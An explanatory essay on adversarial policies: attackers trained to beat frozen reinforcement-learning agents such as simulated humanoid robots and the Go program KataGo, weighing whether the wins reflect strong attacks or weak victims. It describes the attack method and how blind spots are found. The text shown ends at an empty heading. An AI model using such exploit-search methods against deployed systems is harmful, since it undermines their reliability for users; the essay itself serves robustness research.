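# Strong attacks or weak victims: why trained reinforcement learning agents lose to adversarial policies

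## What an adversarial policy is, and the two explanations of why it wins

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained to beat one other program. The target is usually a skilled player trained by reinforcement learning, and the attacker can make only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described such attackers in games between simulated robots, where some won while lying on the ground in contorted positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described an attacker that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, even though the attacker played so poorly that most amateurs could defeat it. One explanation of these wins is that the method of attack is powerful enough to break almost any agent, and the competing explanation is that the agents that lost were weak.

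### Learning by playing oneself

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward the agent can expect. Nobody has to specify which moves are good. For example, a simulated penalty taker can learn from a single number at the end of each attempt, positive for a goal and negative for a miss.

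In a two-player game, part of the environment is another player, so an agent in training needs someone to practise against. The game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, as in chess, Go or a penalty shootout. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself or, if the two roles differ as a kicker's and a goalkeeper's do, against a second agent that learns alongside it. These opponents improve at roughly the agent's own pace, and they all play to win.

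One would expect an agent trained through self-play to be hard to trick, and theory offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

In idealised self-play, each player works out a complete answer to the other's current policy before anything else changes. Adam Gleave, then a graduate student at Berkeley, explained in a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that ordinary self-play updates both sides after a short stretch of games, so each takes only a small step towards that answer. Filan added that if an agent mishandles some odd position, its copy probably mishandles it too and never learns to steer the game there, so the agent never loses the games that would correct the fault.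 Gleave agreed, and thought the same could happen to two agents in different roles that only ever train against each other.

### The attacker as another player

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do. In the one that Gleave and colleagues proposed, the attacker plays against the victim as its opponent. The best-known attacks on neural networks instead add faint, calculated noise to an image. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives an example in which this noise changes a classifier's output from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. An adversarial policy cannot edit the victim's inputs directly, so it can change what the victim observes only by moving its own body or, in Go, placing its own stones.

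The restriction is meant to make the attack realistic. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot change chosen pixels in the image. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival program's data feed, but cannot edit other people's orders. Gleave told Filan that anyone who could write directly into a robot's sensors would have much easier ways to break the robot.

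The victim is also frozen: its parameters stay fixed while the attacker trains. Gleave and colleagues defend this as the usual condition of deployed systems, since engineers in safety-critical fields commonly validate a model and then stop changing it. Freezing also makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Suppose the game is in state s and the adversary takes action a. The victim draws its action a_v from its fixed policy π_v, and the rules of the game, T, produce the next state. Because π_v never changes, the adversary can treat the victim and the rules together as one unfamiliar environment:

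T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(s)

Because the victim is frozen, the attacker faces a one-player problem and can use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker does not need the victim's weights. In the robot experiments it could only observe the victim's actions, while in the Go experiments it could also run the victim's network on any position. Wang and colleagues call their training procedure victim-play. The adversary plays repeatedly against the frozen victim and learns only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves too would teach it to imitate the victim.

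The contest is lopsided, and Gleave had some sympathy for the losing side. He said that if someone could keep playing him at chess and wipe his memory after every game, they would probably find a move that he reliably answered with something incredibly stupid.

The threat model also requires a zero-sum game. When players share a task, an attacker can ruin the victim's score just by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an example from a coin-collecting game. Every victim scored zero against a standard adversary, including one that had averaged 0.98 in training, because the adversary had learned to collect no coins. Those scores are not evidence of a flaw in the victims. In a zero-sum game, an attacker gains nothing from this kind of sabotage, because a player who gives up loses.

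### Measuring the worst case

Game theory has a standard measure of how badly a policy can lose. Write v(π, σ) for the average score of policy π against an opponent σ. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opponent that holds this score lowest. The value of the game, v*, is the score that a perfect player can guarantee against anybody:

v* = max over π of min over σ of v(π, σ)

Exploitability is the gap between that guarantee and what π gets against its best response:

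exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy's exploitability separately for each player position and then averages over the positions. A perfect policy scores zero on this measure.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how exploitability is calculated. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the optimal policy, playing each option a third of the time, and a game value of 0. Suppose a player instead plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points a game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the player's exploitability is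 the game value minus the player's average score against it, or 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10.

Constant paper beats the rock-lover but loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. The rock-lover, in turn, beats constant scissors by an average of 0.10 a game. These results form a cycle, which is called non-transitivity, and where it occurs no single ranking by strength can predict every result. The example also shows how a weakness can stay hidden. Timbers and colleagues point out that a perfect player, who mixes the three moves evenly, only ties in the long run with someone who always plays rock. The perfect player also ties with the rock-lover, so even years of games between them would not reveal the rock-lover's weakness.

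Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, so nobody can compute a best response exactly, and researchers train an approximate one instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different work from Murphy's, describes holding the policy fixed, training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and reporting how often the exploiter succeeds. An adversarial policy is an exploiter of this kind. Its result is a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well. Reliable wins therefore reveal a weakness in the policy, but failure doesn't show that the policy is strong, since the adversary may have been badly trained.

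### Why skill is no guarantee

A player can be very strong on average and still have a terrible worst case. Gleave gave Filan the constructed example of a perfect player with an added detector that tries to recognise one particular opponent. When the detector fires, the player resigns. It still plays perfectly against everyone else, so its average result over a large field of opponents barely changes. With a thousand opponents, it plays perfectly against 999 of them. Its worst case is still total defeat, and the opponent who beats it may be very bad at the game.

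As Gleave said, nobody trains an agent like this on purpose. He suggested that self-play may have a milder version of the same effect, leaving a very small region of possible opponents against which the agent plays very badly, and which training never reaches without a systematic search.

The example also shows a limit of exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly better. They therefore ask how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training the exploiter needs before it starts to win.

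### Weak victims or strong attacks

Gleave (2023) presented the two explanations side by side on one slide of a lecture to Berkeley's CS188 course in late April 2023. The slide, titled "Competing Explanations", lists them as "Victim Policy Is Stupid" and "Adversarial Attacks Are Strong". It comes between the robot results and the Go results.

Strong attacks and weak victims can both partly explain the same result, because a win rate depends on both players. An adversary might win 90% of its games by using a mediocre attack on a poor victim or a very good attack on a decent one. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that test the same attack against better victims, or better attacks against the same victim.

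"Stupid" is also ambiguous, and much of the dispute depends on how one reads it. It can mean that an agent has a general weakness, or low skill in most of the situations that arise in the task. The extreme case is the chess program that always resigns. It can also mean that an agent has a blind spot, a limited class of situations that it handles very badly although it is otherwise skilled. The extreme case is Gleave's perfect player with the detector. If a blind spot counts as stupidity, every agent that loses to an adversary is stupid by definition, and the weak-victim explanation is empty. It is informative only if it means that these agents lost because they were poor players overall, and that better ones would withstand adversaries.

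The strong-attack explanation also needs to be more precise. Wang and colleagues assume that their victim has weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. They therefore expect some winning line to exist, and would find it notable only if an attacker found one with little computing and without first becoming a strong player. So they judge an attack by its win rate and the computing it uses in training and in play, which rules out the trivial attack of training another copy of KataGo for longer than the victim. They also look for a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary.

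Such a cycle is good evidence that the adversary is not simply the better player, but much weaker evidence that the victim plays well, since poor players can form cycles too. To tell a blind spot from general weakness, we need an independent measure of the victim's ordinary skill, and the obvious choice is its record against people.

The robots did badly on that measure. Gleave and colleagues had called them state of the art, which was fair by the standards of the field in 2019, but by the time of the interview Gleave conceded that he had "not attacked any truly state of the art policies". Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the first victims played below human level, which left open whether they were vulnerable because of their limited capability. They give this as the motive for attacking a superhuman Go program next. Gleave gives a second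 motive in his lecture. Go programs search ahead before they move, and he wanted to know whether doing so would remove this kind of vulnerability.

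## The simulated-robot experiments that raised the question

The first adversarial policies beat simulated robots that another team had trained. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, built several two-player contests in a physics simulator and trained agents for them through self-play. They wanted to show that competition in a simple setting can produce complicated behaviour. Their agents learned to run, block, duck, tackle, kick and fool opponents, although nobody had programmed those skills. The team published the trained agents, and Gleave and colleagues used them as victims. Gleave told Filan that this was fairer than training his own victims, because nobody could then blame the losses on a mistake in his training.

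### The games and the training

Three of the games use humanoid bodies. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins by putting the ball between the posts. Otherwise, the goalkeeper wins, provided it has stayed close to the goal. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers compete in a round arena, and a wrestler wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. A fourth game, Sumo Ants, is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

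Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. It has no camera. In the humanoid games, an adversary that doesn't touch the victim can therefore change only 24 of the numbers the victim observes.

Bansal and colleagues trained the victims against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps according to Gleave and colleagues. Gleave gave Filan a looser range of 500 million to two billion. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as their victims.

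The two kinds of training were otherwise similar, as Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. Both used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The adversary began as a network with random weights and received one signal at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim from different random starts and kept the best.

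Gleave had not expected this to work. An untrained agent that is rewarded only for beating a good opponent may never discover how to win. He told Filan that his co-author Michael Dennis had been "stubborn enough" to keep trying.

### Win rates

In slides for a talk on the work, Gleave and colleagues showed each adversary alongside a normal opponent, an agent that Bansal and colleagues had trained for the same role through self-play.

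| Game | Victim | Normal opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

The last two rows each describe one of three victims. The paper gives the same figures for You Shall Not Pass and 62% for the Sumo adversary, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test of 1,000 games.

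The adversaries in the first two games never stand up. The blocker drops to the ground and twists its limbs, and the runner falls over without being touched. The goalkeeper does much the same and doesn't try to stop the ball, while the kicker fails to kick properly or loses its balance.

Both of these adversaries play roles that win by default if the runner collapses or the kicker never shoots. Gleave told Filan that early trials with the kicker as the adversary had gone less well, so the team focused on the goalkeeper. He suspected that a kicker could also learn to exploit its opponent, but that it would be harder to train because it would have to make the goalkeeper fall, then get up itself and score.

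In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. The first of the three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% of games against the second victim and 45% against the third, which was worse than normal opponents did. Bansal and colleagues had called a game a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule to make such a fall a loss. The change lets an adversary win without contact, but it also means that the victims had trained under a rule that punished an unforced fall less severely.

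*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* independently repeats the experiments with the same victims and reports broadly similar results. The adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, they won 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. The second Sumo victim, which lost only 12% of its games here, had lost 62% to the original adversary. The gap may come from luck in training or from a difference in set-up, but in either case one failed attempt to train an adversary would have been poor evidence that this victim was safe.

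### Opponents that move at random or not at all

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost just because they had never seen an opponent on the floor and would have failed against anything unfamiliar. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force on its joints. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and both Sumo games.

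For the runner, this is evidence against the crudest version of the weak-victim explanation. An opponent thrashing on the ground looks much like the adversary to a human viewer, yet the runner got past it almost every time. Only training produced the movements that brought the runner down. As another sign of robustness, Gleave told Filan that Bansal and colleagues had pushed one of their agents with random forces and it coped well.

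The kickers, by contrast, have a general weakness, since they often fail at their basic task even when nobody is opposing them. The random and lifeless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of their games in Kick and Defend. In the independent repetition, the three kickers beat a motionless goalkeeper in only about 60%, 41% and 61% of attempts. The adversary's 93% win rate therefore overstates the damage done by the attack, because the kickers would have missed many of those shots anyway.

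### Victims that cannot see the opponent

In the most informative control, Gleave and colleagues left the victim's network unchanged but replaced the opponent's joint positions in its input with fixed numbers typical of the start of a game. They called this a masked victim. If the adversary were winning by getting in the way, a masked victim should do no better against it than an unmasked one, and probably worse.

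In You Shall Not Pass, masking the runner's view of its opponent cut the adversary's win rate from 86% to 1%. But it raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, because the runner could no longer see what it had to avoid.

The runner reaches the line 99 times in 100 when it can't see the adversary, so it is clearly able to run. Its response to seeing the adversary's body turns a near-certain win into a probable loss, which fits a blind spot better than a general lack of skill. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal reasoner, for whom extra information is never harmful because it can ignore what is useless.

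One could still call that stupid, because a competent human runner would see that the blocker was lying down and run past. But we can't tell from the masking test whether a better-trained runner would have learned to do the same, or would still have reacted similarly to a rarer set of postures.

Gleave and colleagues used the same figures to describe a cycle of four policies, in which the adversary beats the normal victim, which beats the normal opponent, which beats the masked victim, which beats the adversary. The normal runner wins only 52% or 53% of its games against the normal blocker, but the non-transitivity does not depend on that result. The adversary is much better than the normal blocker at stopping the normal runner and much worse at stopping the masked one, so no single ranking of the two blockers fits both results.

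The effect of masking is less certain outside You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in their other games. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reproduces the effect in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner won 99.2% of its games against the adversary, but not elsewhere. The paper suggests this is because the victim in the other games observes the opponent's position relative to its own, so a fixed value makes the opponent appear to follow the victim around. According to the paper, Gleave and colleagues had adjusted the masked position as the victim moved.

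### Humanoids and ants

Image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs contain more numbers, and Gleave and colleagues expected the same of robots. The two Sumo games seemed to confirm this, because adversaries did much worse with ant bodies, whose position takes 15 numbers to describe, than with humanoid bodies, whose position takes 24. In the independent repetition, the attack failed against all four ant victims.

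If the number of dimensions is the cause, the result supports the strong-attack explanation and is rather worrying. Camera images contain far more than 24 numbers, so an agent that sees through a camera should give an attacker many more ways to manipulate it, however well it plays.

But ants are also more stable than humanoids, Gleave told Filan, because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. An ant that applies a constant force to its joints stays up, while a humanoid has to keep correcting its balance. On this account, the humanoids lost more often because they had the harder physical task and had not mastered it, which favours the weak-victim explanation. Filan proposed separating the two causes with a match between an ant adversary and a humanoid victim. Gleave liked the idea, but his team had worked only with the agents that Bansal and colleagues published, none of which had been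 trained for mixed matches.

### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, 128 numbers from the inner layers of the policy network, at each time step. They fitted a density model, a statistical description of which combinations of activations are common and which are rare, to data from games against one normal opponent. They then used the model to estimate how probable the victim's activations were when it faced other opponents.

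The victim's activations were least probable against adversaries. Against other normal opponents, they were about as probable as in new games against the first normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as improbable as against a random opponent. Gleave took the overall pattern as a sign that the adversary had found states that badly confused the victim.

That reading fits the masking result, but it explains less than it seems to. The paper describes the random opponent's activations as only slightly more probable than the adversary's, although Gleave later told Filan that the gap was large. If the paper's description is right, the random blocker made the runner's activations almost as unusual as the adversary did, yet the runner still won over 99% of the time. In that case, unusual activations are a poor predictor of failure. The density model also cannot distinguish between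 the two explanations, because a strong agent with a rare blind spot and a mediocre agent with many faults could both show improbable activations when they lose.

Gleave told Filan that nobody had a great understanding of what was going on, but he offered a guess. During self-play, a kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. A goalkeeper that contorts its body could push this cue far beyond its normal range, and the kicker would then adjust so much that it loses its balance.

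### More training for the normal opponents

Unlike a normal opponent, an adversary gets 20 million steps of practice against a victim that cannot change. That much practice might improve any opponent. Gleave told Filan that his team had tested this by taking a normal opponent from self-play and training it with the attack method. It did not improve at all, though it already won many of its games at the start and might have been expected to overtake the adversaries.

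The failure is evidence against the idea that practice against a frozen victim is enough to beat it. These victims had no weakness that an opponent could reach by making small improvements to ordinary play, and were vulnerable only to policies quite unlike those they had faced in training. Gleave also suspected that his method had missed other adversarial policies, because most training runs that start from random weights make no progress against a reasonably capable victim.

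### Retraining the victim

If the victim's fault is narrow, an obvious remedy is to train it against the adversary that exposed the fault. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, training the runner for 20 million more steps, as many as the adversary had received. One version trained only against the adversary and learned to beat it, but forgot how to play against a normal blocker. A second version faced the adversary in half of its games and a normal blocker in the other half, and it kept most of its ordinary skill. The normal blocker won 57% of its games against this second version, up from 48% before the retraining.

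According to the slides, the old adversary's win rate fell from 86% to 11% against the hardened runner. Gleave and colleagues then froze this runner and trained a new adversary against it by the same method. The new adversary won 88% of its games against the hardened runner and 76% against the original runner, which it had not trained against.

The new adversary wins by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the old one made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave took this as a sign that the hardened runner was meaningfully more robust, since confusing it no longer worked and the adversary had to interfere physically.

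An advocate of the strong-attack explanation can point out that the repair took as much training as the attack, and that repeating the attack defeated the repair completely. But tripping over a body on the floor is an ordinary failure that can be explained without a special theory of neural networks. The runner may never have learned to watch for obstacles, and 20 million steps of extra practice against one or two opponents may have been too little to teach it. One round of repair in one game cannot show whether the faults would eventually run out. Tseng and colleagues later studied that question with repeated rounds of retraining in Go.

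### What the robots could not decide

Different victims support different explanations. There is a good case that the runner had a blind spot, but the kickers were poor at their basic task, so their losses are much weaker evidence that attacks can break good agents.

Even the runner's ordinary skill is hard to judge, because its record of 52% or 53% comes from games against the blocker it had trained with, and two mediocre players could produce the same record as two excellent ones. Gleave told Filan that the robots were "pretty good kickers, but they're not about to win the World Cup". None of the tests compared a victim with a person.

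The sample was also narrow. Gleave and colleagues list as limitations that they tested one family of games and only victims trained through self-play, and that an adversary's actions translated rather simply into what its victim observed. The attack also had room for improvement, since it used a general-purpose training algorithm. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, later introduced one designed specifically for attacking a victim.

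A victim that played better than any human would provide a much clearer test. Gleave predicted the outcome in the interview with Filan, before his team had attacked any superhuman program. He expected a neural network playing on its own to lose to an adversary, however strong the network was. He thought a program that also looked several moves ahead would be much harder to beat, because the adversary would have to keep it fooled even after it could see the consequences of a stupid move.

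## The case that the victims are weak

On the weak-victim view, the adversaries won because of flaws in the robots, and their wins are little evidence that the attack is strong. One version of this view is that the robots were poor at their tasks, so better agents will not fail this way. Another is that the fault lies in self-play, which can leave an agent inexperienced in some situations even if it plays the rest of the game well.

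### Agents that were not good enough

In the general-weakness version of this argument, the robots lose because they are beginners. A kicker that often fails to score past a motionless goalkeeper is a beginner by any reasonable standard, and beginners are easy to disrupt. Chess beginners fall for traps that a grandmaster sees at once, but this doesn't show that the traps are powerful against chess players in general.

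Gleave told Filan that many people whose opinions he respects hold a similar view about image classifiers. They think adversarial examples will disappear once classifiers match human accuracy on natural images, and they can point to humans, who don't seem to suffer much from adversarial examples. Filan objected that classifiers had already reached human accuracy. Gleave replied that they had done so on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but not on a photo somebody had just taken with a phone. He suggested that image collections contain artefacts, patterns that happen to go with the right label. A classifier can score well by relying on these patterns, and an attacker can tamper with them fairly easily. A classifier that recognised images as well as a person does would need them less.

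In his 2023 lecture, Gleave listed a stronger form of the idea as a hypothesis to test, namely that adversarial examples might go away when models are strongly superhuman.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because we don't know how people would fare against an attack as thorough as those used on neural networks. Many of those attacks calculate exactly how each small change to the input would alter the output, and nobody can do that to a human brain. Gleave suggested that evolution may have given humans a kind of adversarial training, because their prey tries to camouflage itself. He saw this as some reason for optimism. But if he is right, people are robust because they had to cope with deception, and skill at recognising ordinary objects might not be enough to make a system robust.

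### Ratings and cycles

The claim that better agents won't lose to bad opponents assumes that "better" has a stable meaning. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set out when it does. They describe a game by a function φ(x, y), the advantage of agent x over agent y, which could be x's chance of winning minus one half. The game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and the advantage is the difference between the two ratings:

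φ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this form is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A game is transitive if an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, and cyclic if each agent's advantages against some opponents cancel its disadvantages against others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Self-play relies on the transitive part. If the second version of an agent beats the first, and the third beats the second, the method takes for granted that the third also beats the first. Balduzzi and colleagues use a toy example, the disc game, in which this fails. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates x₁ and x₂, and its advantage over another agent is

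φ(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The best answer to any opponent lies on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. Suppose that training starts at the edge and that each new version is the best answer to the one before. The second version beats the first. The third beats the second but only ties with the first, and the fourth loses to the first. The fifth is identical to the first. Every step improves the agent against its current opponent, but the agent ends up no stronger than it started.

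Balduzzi and colleagues add that an agent that seems inferior may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For instance, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

### The spinning top

How much this matters for strong agents depends on how large the cyclic part is at high levels of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the cyclic part shrinks as players improve. They picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top, where a strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every position. Height represents general strength, and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is very wide, and the top narrows to a point near perfect play.

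Czarnecki and colleagues start from what makes a game worth playing. People want practice to improve their play, and they want a variety of styles that counter one another. Middling players with different openings can therefore form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers argue that style matters much less at the highest level, where the better player usually wins.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number, and both players then look up which of them should win that pairing and play accordingly. Nobody plays Go like this, and such strategies would be weak, so they place these strategies in the middle of the spinning top and expect far fewer cycles among the strongest strategies.

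A simplified version of the theory predicts that a champion should lose only to other very strong players, who would also beat amateurs. Sort the strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Now suppose that an adversary beats a champion, the champion beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. All three must share a layer, because no player can be in a lower layer than a player it beats. But if the layers near the top are small and contain only excellent players, an amateur can't share a layer with a champion, so this cycle shouldn't occur.

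If this is right, the robots' losses are a sign of weakness. Gleave told Filan that he would have guessed a penalty shootout was mostly transitive, since he doesn't expect to beat a professional footballer, and that he was surprised by how non-transitive it was. Both observations fit the spinning top, with professional footballers near the narrow top and the robots in the wide middle, where one should expect some absurd opponent to beat them. Czarnecki and colleagues also argue that stronger agents need a smaller variety of opponents to keep improving, so self-play should become safer as agents improve.

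Wang and colleagues derived the corresponding prediction for Go, that results involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. They reported that their attack contradicted it.

### How good the evidence for the narrow top is

The best support comes from human chess. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) searched more than a billion game records from two online servers for cycles at each rating level. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where the number of players also peaked, and became rarer towards both ends of the rating range.

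Czarnecki and colleagues had already found the same shape in games between programs. For most games they built about 1,000 players, varying how far each one searched ahead to change its strength and its random seed to change its behaviour. They also included some players that tried to lose. Their Go experiment used a board of only three by three points.

Neither study sampled players who had practised for millions of moves against one frozen victim. The people on the chess servers were mostly trying to win against whoever they met, and the programs didn't learn from their opponents. An adversary could therefore exist at the highest level of chess without appearing in either study's data.

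*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) also gives a mathematical reason to expect such samples to look orderly. It shows that cycles tend to vanish as players become more alike. If one player's advantage over another changes smoothly with their traits, it is approximately linear across a small enough range of traits, and a linear advantage is a difference in ratings. The exception is a group gathered at a point where no small change of traits helps. Strong players may therefore look transitive because they resemble one another, even if a very different player could beat them. Cebra and Strang mention the Go adversaries as an example of cycles that depend on which players one compares.

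The theory also guarantees less than the layers suggest. Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games don't divide into strict layers, and they prove a weaker result about groups of strategies. To form the top group, they compute an equilibrium, the mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average, and take every strategy in that mixture. They then remove this group and repeat with the remaining strategies. When both sides choose their best mixture, a higher group at least breaks even against a lower one, but an individual strategy from the higher group may still lose to one from the lower group.

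Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. The top group is still rock, paper and scissors, and the new move forms a lower group. But a player who always chooses rock loses to the new move every time. A frozen victim is often much closer to a single strategy than to a well-chosen mixture, so this theorem doesn't guarantee that it is safe from lower groups. The prediction that champions are safe from weak opponents depends on the stricter picture, which is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that learning algorithms can produce highly exploitable strategies, and suggest that cycles may affect algorithms more than people.

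### How self-play leaves gaps

The training version of the argument is about which situations the victim practised, so it can apply even to a good player. Self-play limits these situations in several ways.

Suppose a runner stumbles whenever the body in front of it twists on the ground in a certain way. A copy of the runner would share the fault, and in You Shall Not Pass the runner trains only against versions of one blocker, none of which has learned to lie down and twist. Its training therefore doesn't correct the fault.

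The blocker could, in principle, discover the trick, but it would have to drop to the floor and then learn the particular movements that disrupt the runner. A blocker that has learned only part of this presumably does worse than one that stands and blocks, so training favors standing. Self-play gives it little time to learn the rest. Gleave mentioned updating both players after something like 100,000 time steps, whereas he thought 10 or 20 million brought an adversary reasonably close to a best response.

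Eventually the pair reaches a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy slightly. This is not necessarily a global (Nash) equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues point out that because the runner lost, it cannot have reached a global equilibrium with its training partner. They expected their attack to work even on victims in a local equilibrium, because the adversary starts with random weights and does not have to unlearn standing up. A local equilibrium would also explain why further training against a frozen victim did not help a normal opponent.

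Filan wondered whether self-play was a series of adversarial attacks, in which each version finds a silly trick against the last and then learns to resist it. Gleave expected that many updates were like this, and that some improved the agent's play in general while others only fitted it to its current opponent. Wang and colleagues infer that self-play will usually have found the easy exploits already and made the victim immune to them. The remaining exploits are those that self-play has trouble finding, so we should expect a successful adversary to play strangely.

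*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how self-play can also go in cycles, with an agent forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself. One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against a mixture of all previous versions. Bansal and colleagues similarly trained the robots against randomly chosen older opponents. This helps an agent remember what it has learned, but it can't teach a defence against something that no earlier opponent did.

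The two versions therefore lead to different predictions about what will happen as agents improve. If general weakness is the problem, enough skill should fix it, however the agent acquired that skill. If self-play is the problem, even a superhuman agent could have large gaps in its experience, and the fix would be to change its training, perhaps by using a more varied population of opponents.

### A rule of thumb carried too far

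Lack of practice explains why the victim has no good answer to an adversary, but not why its answer is so bad. Filan compared the victim to himself as a non-expert Go player, vulnerable to moves that look like part of a standard opening but call for a very different reply. Gleave thought this was a pretty good intuition, though he was wary of comparing people with neural networks. An agent that has seen a small set of situations matches a new one to something familiar and applies a rule of thumb that has always worked. In a sufficiently extreme situation, it takes the rule too far. For example, Gleave guessed that the kicker overreacts to a contorted goalkeeper.

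The retrained runner lost more often to a normal blocker than it had before, which is some indirect evidence that the original runner was weak. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original may have relied on cues that were useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate. Giving up those cues would then have made it worse against normal opponents. But the decline was only nine percentage points, and the runner may just have forgotten some of its skill while learning something else.

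### Why random opponents fail

The main objection to the weak-victim view is that weakness alone can't explain why the runner and the sumo wrestlers lost so often to a trained adversary but almost never to a random opponent.

A random opponent sets a low standard, so the runner's success against random thrashing doesn't show that it was good. Even a mediocre chess player beats somebody who moves at random. This would explain the pattern more fully if the adversary had won by playing well, but the adversary in You Shall Not Pass was useless at ordinary blocking and won only 1% of the time against the masked runner.

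A better answer is that an opponent has to find a blind spot to exploit it. A chess player who always falls for the same eight-move trap will lose to anyone who knows the trap, but random moves will hardly ever set it. The runner observes 24 numbers describing its opponent's joints. Even if each number could take only two values, that would allow 2^24, or nearly 17 million, postures, and the adversary may need several of them in the right order. Random movement covers very few of these sequences. A trained adversary does better because its reward steers it towards whatever made the runner fall.

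This reply works, but it supports the training version much more than the general-weakness version. If an opponent has to search a huge number of situations to find one that the victim handles badly, the victim probably handles most of the others well enough. The reply also implies that the attack is partly responsible for the loss, because the fault would have stayed hidden without a method that could find it.

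## The case that the attacks are strong

On the strong-attack view, adversaries win because the attacker searches for faults under conditions so favourable that almost any player would eventually lose. This requires that a winning line of play exists against nearly every agent and that the attacker can find it.

### Why a winning line should exist

Nobody can compute perfect play in a game as large as Go, so every trained agent presumably makes some mistakes. An attacker needs only one line of play that it can force and that leads to a losing mistake, so the agent is safe only if it has a good answer to every line an opponent can force.

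Go and chess involve no chance, so if a victim always answers the same position with the same move, an attacker that has beaten it once can win again by repeating its own moves. Leaving draws aside, the best response to such a victim with a given colour wins either every game or none, and one losing mistake by the victim is enough to make it every game. A program that varies its moves is harder to beat consistently, because the attacker must handle a range of replies.

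Filan suggested a more general version of the argument in his interview with Gleave: if an environment has enough dimensions, a trained system will always perform badly in some part of it. Gleave thought that covering every part was probably impossible, although he said there was some controversy about how far the geometry applies to real inputs. He expected the same problem in any powerful learning system, not just neural networks, if it trains through self-play without seeing enough of the possible situations. He doubted that anyone could eliminate the problem without using a lot of compute.

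### What the attacker gains from a frozen victim

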